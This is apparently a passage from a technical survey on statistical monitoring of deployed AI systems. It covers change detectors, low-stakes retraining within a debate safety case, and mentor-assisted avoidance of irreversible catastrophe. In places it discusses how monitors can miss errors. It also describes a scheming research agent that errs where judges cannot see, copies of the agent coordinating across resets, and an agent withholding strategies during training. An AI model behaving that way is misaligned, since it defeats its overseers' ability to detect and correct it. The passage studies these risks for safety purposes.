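Change detection can also catch an agent that normally uses 1,000 commands equally often but starts repeating one of them. No detector that scores actions one at a time can do this, because every command is equally common in normal use. If the agent has switched to a single command, each repetition is 1,000 times as probable as it would normally be. A detector that tests for all 1,000 possible switches at once can raise an alarm after three repetitions in a row.

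### Betting against the absence of change

Another way to measure evidence of a change is to imagine a gambler who bets that it has happened. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each labelled case, stakes about 1% of their current wealth on an error, at odds of 99 to 1. An error doubles the wealth, and a correct verdict reduces it by about 1%. If the error rate is 1%, the bet is fair and the wealth does not grow on average. If the rate is lower, the gambler tends to lose.

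The gambler's wealth is a test martingale, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow while the null hypothesis holds. Here the null hypothesis is that the error rate has never exceeded 1%. If the company raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α by Ville's inequality, the same result used for the Bayesian guardrail. For example, when α is 5%, the alarm threshold is 20. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the average wealth on stopping is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%. This limit covers the whole run, so the company can check the wealth after every case.

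If the error rate is 2% from the start, the gambler's wealth reaches 20 after about 770 cases. A late change takes much longer to detect. During 10,000 normal cases, the wealth typically shrinks to about e^(−31). If the error rate then rises to 2%, the wealth takes about 8,000 more cases just to return to 1.

CUSUM avoids this by adding a new gambler with fresh money at each case and following the richest one. Because new gamblers keep arriving, one is certain to get rich by luck eventually, so CUSUM guarantees only a minimum average time to a false alarm.

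A company that wants at most a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm must accept a delay that grows with the length of the normal period. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that this is unavoidable even for a detector that uses the exact distributions before and after the change. For some change times t, the delay is at least of order

ln(t/α) / (Kullback–Leibler divergence).

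Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% after a million cases takes about 4,300 more cases with α = 5%, ignoring constants. The delay grows slowly enough that the stronger guarantee may be worth the extra wait.

### When the normal distribution is unknown

The gambler's odds were fair because the company knew the normal error rate, but it seldom knows the normal distribution of its inputs or of a monitor's scores. Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, avoid the need to know that distribution by using ranks. The detector, which needs no labels, ranks each new score among all scores so far, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If the scores are exchangeable, the ranks (with ties broken at random) are independent and uniformly distributed, whatever distribution the scores came from. A gambler can then bet that the next rank will be above 1/2, and Ville's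 inequality applies as before.

This method adds scores from after the change to the reference pool, which makes the change harder to detect over time. Suppose that 100 normal scores come first and every later score is higher than all of them. The first new score has the top rank. After 100 new scores, the average rank of the next one is only about 0.75, and after 900 it is 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected for unchanged data. If the gambler has not won enough by then to signal a change, that may never happen.

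In 2026 Shaer and colleagues proposed comparing every new score with a fixed reference set. This stops the contamination, but an unlucky reference set distorts every later rank, as it does for an anomaly detector. A gambler could then win a lot of money even if the data had not changed. To prevent this, their method deducts an amount from every bet in proportion to the reference set's margin of error. With 100 reference cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 14 percentage points. A change that moves the average rank from 0.50 to 0.60 would therefore give the gambler no profit on average, however long the change lasts.

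Two repairs followed in September and October 2026. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by calculating exact odds. A set of 99 reference scores divides the scale into 100 slots, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it falls into the top slot, that slot is probably wider than average, so the chance that the next score also falls there rises from 1/100 to 2/101. In general, with n reference scores, the probability that new score number t falls into a given slot is

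(1 + number of earlier new scores in that slot) / (n + t).

Bets at these odds are exactly fair on average over possible reference sets, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The gain is large when reference data are scarce. Kuang and Xia tested the method on small photographs that they replaced with corrupted versions. They scored each image by how uncertain an image classifier was about it. With 30 reference images, their detector needed 23 images to catch 80% of the severe corruptions, while Shaer and colleagues' older method needed 3,757. With 20 reference images, their detector needed 28, and the older method did not reach 80% within 5,000.

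Bets on high or low ranks still miss some changes. If the scores become more spread out but remain centred on the same value, the average rank stays at 1/2. In simulations of three such changes, this version of the detector rarely detected the change within 1,000 cases, while a version that bet on whether ranks would be extreme nearly always did. A company can divide the starting wealth equally between the two, which leaves each gambler with half the wealth it would otherwise have, but the company has to think of the kinds of change to bet on.

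A small reference set also limits how reliably a shift can be detected, however long monitoring continues. Even an endless stream of new data, which would determine the new distribution exactly, adds nothing to what the company knows about the old one. Kuang and Xia calculate that with 20 reference cases and a shift of half a standard deviation in normally distributed data, no test that keeps false alarms below 5% for every normal distribution can detect the shift with a probability above about 72%.

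The October repair, by Liu and colleagues, deals with late changes. They keep the tax but divide the gambler's initial wealth among infinitely many accounts, one for each possible starting time. Each account makes no bets until its starting time, so the one that starts just after the change has lost nothing. The shares add up to 1, which preserves the limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm. The shares also shrink slowly enough that the delay grows only logarithmically with the length of the normal period.

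In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, Shaer and colleagues' older method had a median delay of 24 cases when the shift was present from the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal cases. In the second setting, the new method detected 90% of shifts within 72 cases, compared with 245 for the older one. On photographs, with 1,000 reference images and a shift after 8,000 clean images, the median delay was 51 images for the new method and 245 for the older one. The theory assumes that the new distribution stays fixed after the change, though the new method also did well on gradual changes in simulations.

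All these detectors reduce each input to a score chosen in advance. For text and images, Zhou and colleagues let the gambler learn from past data which feature to measure next, for example by prompting a language model to suggest what has changed. Each bet compares the feature's value in the new case with its average in a reference set, which the gambler may not use to choose the feature. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only as the reference set grows toward infinity, but sets of 30 cases worked in their experiments. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, the adaptive detectors found changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

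### Changes that do harm

A change in the inputs may not affect a predictor's accuracy, in which case an alarm wastes the reviewers' time. In 2022, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed testing directly for harmful changes. Their method uses labelled cases to compute an upper bound on the original error rate and a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level no matter how the data change.

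The average error rate since deployment changes slowly after a long good record. Suppose the error rate is 1% for 900,000 actions and then jumps to 10%, and the tolerance is a rise of one percentage point. Even if reviewers label every action, the average does not pass 2% until 112,500 actions after the jump, which takes nearly five days.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test instead whether the expected loss has exceeded a limit ε at any time. Their gambler's wealth after each case is multiplied by

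1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is the loss, between 0 and 1, and the stake λ may depend only on earlier cases. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1.01, this is the gambler from the earlier example. They run one gambler for each alarm threshold the company might use and reject a threshold once its gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ. If no threshold survives, the model itself needs replacing. They applied the method to outlier detection and prediction sets under several kinds of shift. The false-alarm guarantee covers each threshold separately, so it doesn't protect a company that keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

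Timans and colleagues also point out that adaptive conformal methods add up the same differences between loss and target, but use the sum to adjust the predictor rather than to raise an alarm.

Both tests need labels, which are expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by using a second AI model to label the unlabelled cases. The new test estimates the error rate from these labels, then uses a few cases with true labels to measure and subtract the bias. The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the second model is, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy, so the alarm comes earlier.

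In one experiment, a classifier received increasingly noisy images, one labelled and 15 unlabelled per step. Its average error since deployment passed the limit at step 600. The proposed method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the version that used only true labels. A method without any true labels raised no alarm during the test. In a second experiment, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

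The extra labels therefore shortened the delay only modestly. A stronger labelling model shortened it further. In the language-model experiment, the average time to an alarm fell from about 509 steps with the weakest labeller to 450 with GPT-4.1. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

Even a confirmed rise in errors doesn't show that replacing the predictor would help. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, give the example of police districts drawn to balance the workload. If demand grows equally everywhere, response times may get worse even though the old boundaries are still the best ones, whereas better boundaries exist if demand moves from one area to another. Their test therefore estimates the regret of the current decision, using half of the recent data to find the best alternative and the other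 half to compare it with the current decision. A monitor with no better alternative would pass this test even if it had become dangerous, so the test can show when retraining is worthwhile but not whether the monitor is still safe to use.

### Detecting harm without labels

Without true labels, a detector has to infer errors from inputs and predictions alone. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method that uses disagreement between models. D3M trains a classifier whose last layer is a probability distribution over possible layers. For each batch of inputs, it draws many versions of the classifier and records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the average prediction. Before deployment, it does this on batches of normal data. In use, it raises an alarm if the disagreement on a new batch is higher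 than on, say, 90% of the normal batches.

The link between disagreement and error depends on the correct label for each input staying the same. If it does, the correct rule still fits the old data, so when the deployed model's error rate rises, the model disagrees with at least that rule more often than before. Real drift breaks this link because it changes the correct labels. Suppose the monitor's only input is the text of the command to empty a folder. That text stays the same when the folder comes to hold customer records, so all versions of the monitor agree as much as before. D3M then raises alarms at its usual false-alarm rate, even if every verdict on that command is wrong.

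Disagreement doesn't prove that errors have increased, either. Nguyen and colleagues state that it would if it rose by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is the most the old and new input distributions can differ (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event) and ε is the models' maximum error on the old data. But disagreement cannot rise that much when κ is above zero, because a change in the inputs of at most κ can alter the disagreement between two fixed models by at most κ. An alarm therefore shows that the model's accuracy on the new data is uncertain, and somebody still has to label some cases to find out whether it has fallen.

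The method can fail even if the correct labels stay the same. Suppose the deployed model is poorly trained, so that other models fitting the old data already disagree with it often. The maximum disagreement may then be no higher on the new data than on the old, even though some individual models disagree with it more. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case the method detects the change with a probability only on the order of its false-alarm rate.

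The experiments with D3M allowed a 10% false-alarm rate and used three datasets on which models were known to become less accurate. On tissue images from new hospitals, D3M detected the change in 89% of tests with ten images and 99% with 50. On a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, subtly different from the original set, the rates were 40% and 74%. On records of heart patients from different hospitals, they were 38% and 69% and varied widely between runs. In a separate set of hospital records, accuracy barely fell over several years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm.

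False-alarm guarantees need few assumptions because they concern normal conditions, which a company can sample before deployment. Detection is fast only if the new conditions differ enough from the old ones in something the detector measures.

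## Is continual retraining enough when no single decision matters much?

A change detector raises its alarm only after the predictor has begun to make errors. A company could instead retrain the predictor continually and accept errors while it adapts. Paul Christiano's low-stakes argument is that this is good enough when no small number of decisions matters much. The debate safety case relies on this argument.

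### The low-stakes target

Christiano compares an AI system with an aligned one, meaning a system of similar ability that makes the decisions its developers want. The number ρ is the most expected utility that can be lost by making one decision instead of the aligned decision, assuming that all later decisions are aligned. The latency k is the number of decisions the system makes before new feedback changes it.

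The total regret of a run is exactly the sum of the losses from its individual decisions. To see why, we can start with an imagined run of aligned decisions and replace them with the system's actual decisions one at a time, from first to last. Each replacement lowers expected utility by the loss from that decision, and after the last replacement we have the actual run.

This way of counting also covers errors that do harm only in combination. Suppose an agent can delete a database only if the monitor wrongly approves three commands in a row. The first two approvals count as harmless, because an aligned monitor would still refuse the third command. The third approval is counted as causing the entire loss of the database, so the setting is not low-stakes.

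Christiano's goal is a total regret of order ρk√T over T decisions. Buhl and colleagues explain that a setting counts as low-stakes if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small relative to the total value at stake. Each decision adds at most ρ to the regret, so the total can never exceed ρT, and a bound of ρT or more is uninformative. The table gives the target as a fraction of that maximum for a million decisions, ignoring constants. The last column gives the order known for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped functions of the model's parameters.

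| Latency k | Time at 1,000 actions an hour | ρk√T as a share of ρT | ρ√(kT) as a share of ρT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 seconds | 1% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 100% | 3.2% |

With a latency of one hour, meeting Christiano's target would guarantee nothing during the monitor's first six weeks. The target falls to 10% of the maximum only after 100 million actions, which would take more than 11 years.

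For convex losses, k separate learners can achieve the better order by taking turns, as in the conformal method for late outcomes. Each learner receives its feedback before its next turn, so its regret over T/k decisions is of order √(T/k), and the k learners together have regret of order √(kT). The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives this order for a single learner with a constant delay and calls it optimal. Christiano worked through only k = 1 and expected longer delays to be much the same, so his factor of k is a cautious goal rather than a limit on what learners can achieve.

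Feedback often arrives at different speeds. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits regret into the regret of learning without delays and an extra term of order √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. If feedback on each of a million actions arrives 1,000 rounds late, √D is about 32,000. If only 1% of the feedback is that late and the rest is immediate, √D is about 3,200. For online linear regression with late labels, *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives regret of order ln T times the longest delay, where T is the number of rounds, if that is less than √D. With a constant delay of ten rounds over a million rounds, this is about 140, while √D is about 3,200.

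Regret is higher if the learner sees only the loss of the decision it made. For general convex losses, the best bound in *Improved Regret for Bandit Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2024) is of order T^(3/4) + √(dT), where T is the number of decisions and d is the longest delay. For a million decisions, the first term is about 32,000, and an hour's delay roughly doubles the total.

### Unspent regret

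Like other regret bounds, these limit total regret but not when the errors occur. Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, pressed Christiano on this point in an online discussion of Christiano's research agenda. Dai first suggested that developers could use up the permitted regret during training, leaving little for deployment. Christiano replied that this is infeasible because developers don't know the exact bound and can't find every mistake the model could make.

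Dai then pointed out that a system that incurs less regret in training than the bound allows may incur the rest later. Suppose the monitor with the square-root cap makes only 200 errors on its first million actions. The cap at that point is 1,000, so the theorem allows it to be wrong about all of the next 800 actions. If it had already made 1,000 errors, it could make only one more in the next 2,001 actions.

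Christiano accepted the arithmetic but thought an average was enough for his purpose. He wanted to use the system to test repeatedly whether another model was safe. If up to 1,000 tests in a row could fail, developers could run 1,001, which would probably still be a tiny part of the training. This works when developers can freely repeat a test, but a company cannot run its monitor on a live action 1,001 times in the hope that retraining will correct the monitor in the meantime.

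Dai worried mainly about who would supply the corrections. If conditions change after deployment, the system needs new feedback from people, who may be far slower than the AI systems they supervise. Developers would then have to fall behind their competitors or carry on without enough feedback. Christiano agreed that the system could incur the missing regret in this way, but said that the same is true of any machine learning system. He conceded, however, that a system nobody is trying to align can get its new training data from the world itself. He was fairly optimistic that developers could eliminate the human part or reduce it to small, simple questions that a system could learn to answer reliably under any conditions. He put the chance above 50% if the rest of his approach worked.

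If AI agents become 100 times faster while reviewers take as long as before, both k and T rise 100-fold over the same period. Regret of order √(kT) then remains the same share of all decisions, but the number of errors rises 100-fold, and so does the damage possible before each correction. Harm that was tolerable before may therefore become intolerable.

If the developers stop retraining, the bound no longer applies. Christiano said in the same discussion that a system trained for a while and then deployed could perform arbitrarily badly until it learned from corrective data, and that such learning is generally impossible after a catastrophe.

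### Retraining in the debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues design their deployment to be low-stakes. The research agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do work that would take a human one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. Throughout the run, the developers use debate to assess each of the agent's actions and retrain the agent every k steps with the same rewards as before deployment.

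This retraining is the whole support for the claim that the error rate will not drift past its limit. Buhl and colleagues call the argument straightforward but still ask for evidence that the developers have configured the process correctly. Updates must be frequent enough, for example, and must reach every copy of the model. They also give the total regret a second term:

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the error rate that remains even when the agent plays the debate game almost perfectly. With k = 10 and ε′ = 0.1%, the first term is 10,000ρ after a million decisions and the second is 1,000ρ. They are equal at 100 million decisions. Beyond that point the second term dominates, and the average cost per decision never falls below about 0.1% of ρ.

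A claim that the error rate never exceeds a limit is also stronger than a bound on total regret. According to the safety case, sabotaging a piece of research takes at least Z bad actions, more than the agent can fit into one run at its error rate. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the limit is 0.1%, and Z is 50. The agent then makes at most ten errors per run on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance of 50 in one run would be negligible. But 100 runs allow 1,000 errors in total, which is enough to sabotage 20 of them. The safety case therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run, which a regret bound does not provide.

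Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, because a scheming agent might err exactly where the judges cannot see it. As a further check, a version of the model trained for the purpose debates the final paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it is judged true in every debate. If each debate independently missed 10% of false papers, five debates would let through one in 100,000. But all five could miss the same papers, and then 10% would still get through.

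Several gaps remain. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the agent has not avoided certain strategies in training so that developers could not reinforce them. Continual training may also make the agent more capable, so it can do the same harm with fewer bad actions. Copies of the agent might coordinate across resets, and the developers might not follow the protocol. Buhl and colleagues also leave open what should count as a single action, which affects both ρ and k.

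### Wrong or missing feedback

The low-stakes argument depends on feedback that measures how good each decision actually was. Christiano concedes that feedback cannot do this, because the effects of some decisions become clear only years later. He aims instead for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can know at the time. He also warns that low stakes do not make a setting safe if people cannot understand what the system is doing, because thousands of small changes that nobody recognizes as harmful could make conditions worse.

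Random mistakes in the feedback tend to cancel out during training, as Buhl and colleagues note, but systematic ones do not. If reviewers always approve a certain kind of data theft because it looks like a routine backup, retraining teaches the monitor to approve it too. The monitor's measured regret is then zero, and more frequent retraining only makes it learn the mistake sooner.

Reviewers also see only a fraction of all decisions. Suppose they check a random 1% of a million actions, and the monitor combines 100 experts and learns only from those checks. The earlier bound for exponential weights allows about 152 excess errors on the 10,000 checked actions, or about 15,200 in expectation over the whole run. The bound was 1,517 when the monitor received a verdict on every action.

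A random sample is not always available, because acting on a prediction can prevent anyone from observing the outcome needed to score it. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses a hospital system called TREWS, which estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. When the estimate is high, doctors are more likely to give antibiotics, and nobody learns what would have happened without them. Patients who receive only standard care therefore mostly have low predicted risk. The paper shows that tracking the simple error rate among these patients can greatly delay detecting a decline in accuracy.

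They propose tracking calibration at each level of predicted risk instead, and prove that this works under either of two conditions. Under the first, treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have fared equally well without treatment. Under the second, the two groups may differ, but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose that 30% of patients with a given prediction would develop septic shock under standard care, but only 20% of the untreated ones do, because doctors treat those who look worst. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 25% and the bias has not changed, the true rate has risen to 35%. A hospital can detect this rise without knowing the size of the bias. But it cannot confirm from the untreated patients alone that the bias has stayed the same, and doctors' trust in the system may well change with experience, which could change the bias.

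### Networks that stop learning

The regret bounds above also assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have. In 2021 Christiano nevertheless expected networks to behave as if a similar bound held. He argued that if training fails to find the best model, this should hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He thought the experiments he knew of broadly agreed with the theory, and said he would revise his view if the evidence contradicted it.

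Some later evidence counts against relying on continual retraining. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on long sequences of tasks made from two standard image collections. When each task was to tell two kinds of ImageNet photograph apart, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. The networks had become worse at learning new tasks, as well as any forgetting of old ones. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity, and it occurred with many network designs and training methods. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) extended the finding to reinforcement learning and concluded that standard methods eventually learn no better than a shallow network.

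A low-regret learner should not behave like this. If a new network could still reach 89% on a late task, the old network makes about 12 more errors per 100 cases than a new one would, so its regret relative to new networks grows in proportion to the number of cases. More retraining of the same kind does not help, because the retraining causes the decline.

Changes to the training method help. Dohare and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights substantially reduced the loss of plasticity, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. They also introduced continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of the network's least-used units after each example, and it appeared to maintain plasticity indefinitely. This is an experimental finding, not a regret bound. The task sequences were also artificial, so a large monitor that receives related data each week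 may lose plasticity much more slowly.

Researchers have proposed several causes for the loss of plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites explanations based on dormant units and on the curvature of the loss function. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points to nonlinearity. It gives theoretical and experimental evidence that networks with only linear layers keep their plasticity, but such networks can represent only linear relationships. Designers therefore face a tradeoff between representing complex patterns and continuing to learn. Simple linear models with standard losses are also the ones the convex theory covers.

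Another approach treats the network as a black box and manages several copies of it. Baby, Han and colleagues (*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, 2025) start copies at different times, as the earlier method for tracking experts does. After a change, at least one copy has trained on at least a quarter of the new data and nothing older. The method estimates each copy's recent accuracy from labelled cases held out of training, then uses the best copy or a weighted combination.

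If the data have stayed the same for r rounds with m held-out cases in each, the chosen model's accuracy is within order 1/√(mr) of the best in the pool. For m = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, this margin is 10 percentage points after one round and 2 points after 25. The theorem does not show that the best model in the pool is accurate, since that depends on how well the network learns. Like the earlier switching bounds, it requires the number of changes to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

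Baby and colleagues tested the method with five training algorithms on satellite images, news headlines and research papers collected over many years. Average accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of algorithm and dataset, by between 0.1 and 3.2 percentage points, although accuracy sometimes fell briefly after an abrupt change. An older method with a regret guarantee for every interval lowered average accuracy in 12 of the 15, by up to 6.2 points. They explain that the older method's pool may contain no copy trained on enough recent data. The newer method's modest gains depended on receiving the correct labels after every round.

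### When retraining changes the data

Retraining may never settle down if each new model changes the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study a company that repeatedly finds the best model for the data its previous model produced. They prove that the models converge to a single stable model, which is the best one for the data it produces itself, if

ε < γ/β.

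Here ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters move by one unit. The loss function must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, and its slope may change by at most β when the parameters or the data change by one unit. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce that distance by a factor of at least 1,000.

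As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* emphasizes, convergence is not guaranteed if any of these assumptions fails. Suppose a company forecasts the share of requests that are attacks. When the forecast is at least 50%, it imposes strict checks and all the attackers leave. When the forecast is lower, it relaxes the checks and every request is an attack. If the company retrains on the latest data each time, its forecast alternates between 0% and 100% forever and is always completely wrong. This happens because a small change in the model can change the data abruptly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that such jumps are common when people act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold, as users of monitors usually do.

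Farina and Perdomo show that low regret restores a kind of stability without any assumption about how the data respond. Suppose a low-regret algorithm produces T models and the company picks one of them at random for each use. In expectation, no single model would have beaten this random choice on the resulting data by more than the regret divided by T. In the example, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest brings the forecast close to 50%, which lowers its squared error from 1 to about 0.25.

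*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model may have the highest possible loss, and that retraining can converge to it. Suppose a monitor gives user reports a weight w between 0 and 1, and its loss is w²/2 − qw, where q is the quality of the reports. Suppose also that users take more care over their reports when the monitor relies on them more, with q = 0.75w. For any fixed q, the best weight is q. A company that starts with w = 1 therefore retrains to 0.75, then to 0.56, and reaches 0.06 after ten rounds, while users stop taking care over their reports. The loss rises from −0.25 towards 0, the highest possible loss, even though each retraining chose the best weight for the latest data.

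Christiano's definition of regret, like policy regret, would count this loss, but an ordinary training loss would not. A company could therefore minimize its training loss perfectly by retraining and still miss the low-stakes target.

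## What can be guaranteed when one mistake cannot be undone?

Continual retraining corrects a predictor only after it has made an error. This is acceptable under the low-stakes assumption, which rules out errors that do great harm. But an AI agent that erases a company's only copy of its customer records can't make up for the loss by performing well afterwards.

### Why trial and error fails

Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar system can use command A or command B. One repairs the database, and the other erases it for good. From then on, the agent earns 1 per round if the database exists and 0 if it does not. If this were an ordinary prediction problem, a learner would make at most one mistake, because the first outcome reveals which command is right. Here, an agent that makes that mistake earns 0 in every later round.

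No learner can be safe both when command A erases the database and when command B does. Let p be the probability that the learner tries A first. The chance of disaster is p if A erases the database and 1 − p if B does. At least one of these is 50% or more, so in one of the two cases the learner loses on average at least about half of all possible rewards, however long the run.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and describes how earlier guarantees avoid it. Some assume that the agent returns to its starting point at regular intervals, or that it can reach every state from every other. Others assume that it knows in advance what is safe. Still others measure ordinary regret, which stops growing once the agent has erased the database, because every action then earns nothing. If none of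 these approaches is acceptable, the agent needs outside help.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, studies an agent that can ask for help from a mentor, such as a human expert, who follows a fixed rule. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts on its own or asks what the mentor would do and does that. An action's payoff is the probability that it causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe, even if the risks in different rounds are related. The agent never observes these probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

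The goal is for the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero.

To act without asking, the agent has to apply earlier answers to new inputs. The paper assumes that if the mentor's action was safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar one. Specifically, there is a constant L such that using the mentor's action for input x′ on input x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

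This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose L = 1, a million inputs fall at random between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and a coin toss made in advance decides which. The other action's risk of catastrophe rises from zero at the edges of the section to one in 20,000 in the middle, averaging one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It has to guess there, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

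The paper proves in general that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks its mentor tends to zero, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The inputs in the proof are i.i.d., so this can happen even if the data distribution does not change.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either of two conditions is enough. The first is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when some rule in the class makes no mistakes. The inputs can then come in any order, even one chosen by an opponent. The second is that the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are σ-smooth. Cut-offs on a risk score can meet only the second condition.

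The method combines exponential weights with a check for unfamiliar inputs:

1. Ask the mentor in a small random share of rounds, and use the answers to reweight the candidate rules.
2. In every other round, pick a rule at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the nearest earlier input for which the agent asked in step 4 and the mentor took that same action.
4. If that input is too far away, ask. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

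The reweighting limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's rule, and the distance check limits the risk each time it does. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and there are a million rounds. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent asks the mentor in a random 10% of rounds and whenever the nearest suitable input is more than 0.0001 away. It makes about 100 wrong choices, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001, so its total chance of catastrophe is at most about one percentage point above the mentor's. At 1,000 rounds an hour, the mentor answers about 100 questions an hour for six weeks.

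These figures get much worse as inputs take more numbers to describe. With n numbers and T rounds, the bound on the added risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring other factors. For n = 10 and a million rounds, the bound on the added risk is about 52%, and the agent asks in about 72% of rounds. Reducing the bound to 1% would take 10^42 rounds.

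The theorem compares runs of different planned lengths, and its bound tends to zero as the planned length grows. The agent in a longer run is more cautious from the first round. Within any one run, the chance that a catastrophe has already happened can't fall. The bound's convergence therefore doesn't help a company that wants less risk over the next million actions.

The guarantee also limits the agent's risk only relative to the mentor's. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe on each of a million actions, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 37%. The guarantee allows the inputs to change freely but requires the mentor's rule to stay fixed. If a command that used to be safe becomes dangerous and the mentor's rule does not reflect this, the agent can match the mentor perfectly and still cause harm.

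### Acting in a world without resets

In that model, avoiding catastrophe is the only goal. Plaut and colleagues extend it to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions determine what happens next. Their measure of regret, like policy regret, compares the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. It therefore includes all the rewards that an agent can no longer earn after erasing the database.

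They prove that an agent guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the first model also has low regret in the second. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, its behaviour must be safe for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption, including some that describe the chance of moving into a particular group of states. The agent must therefore visit much the same states as the mentor would, and since it mostly takes the same actions there, it earns similar rewards. If the added risk in the first model is at most R, the regret in the second is at most (T + 1)R.

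Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many. Their conditions on the data are similar to those of the first paper, but they add the important assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so the rules of the environment stay the same.

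Both the regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which Plaut and colleagues call "only barely sublinear" when n is large. For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 if n = 1 and 534,000 if n = 10. If the mentor earns 1 in every round, a regret of 32,000 is a loss of about 3%. This limits the chance of an early disaster to about 3%, because such a disaster would lose nearly a million rewards. But a disaster in the last hour would lose at most 1,000 rewards, so the regret bound would permit it even if it were certain, and only the bound on catastrophe itself limits its chance.

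Both methods also need an exact measure of how similar two inputs are. The command to empty a folder of test files is worded almost the same as the command to empty a folder of customer records, so a measure based on wording would let the agent act when it should ask. Plaut and colleagues compare the need for an exact measure to the need for a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not exist.

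Actual detectors fell far short in tests with a video game. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level and succeeded about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over control to a mentor and tested several methods for deciding when to do so. Some of the more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step. This works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin, but it would be of little use if the first wrong move did the damage.

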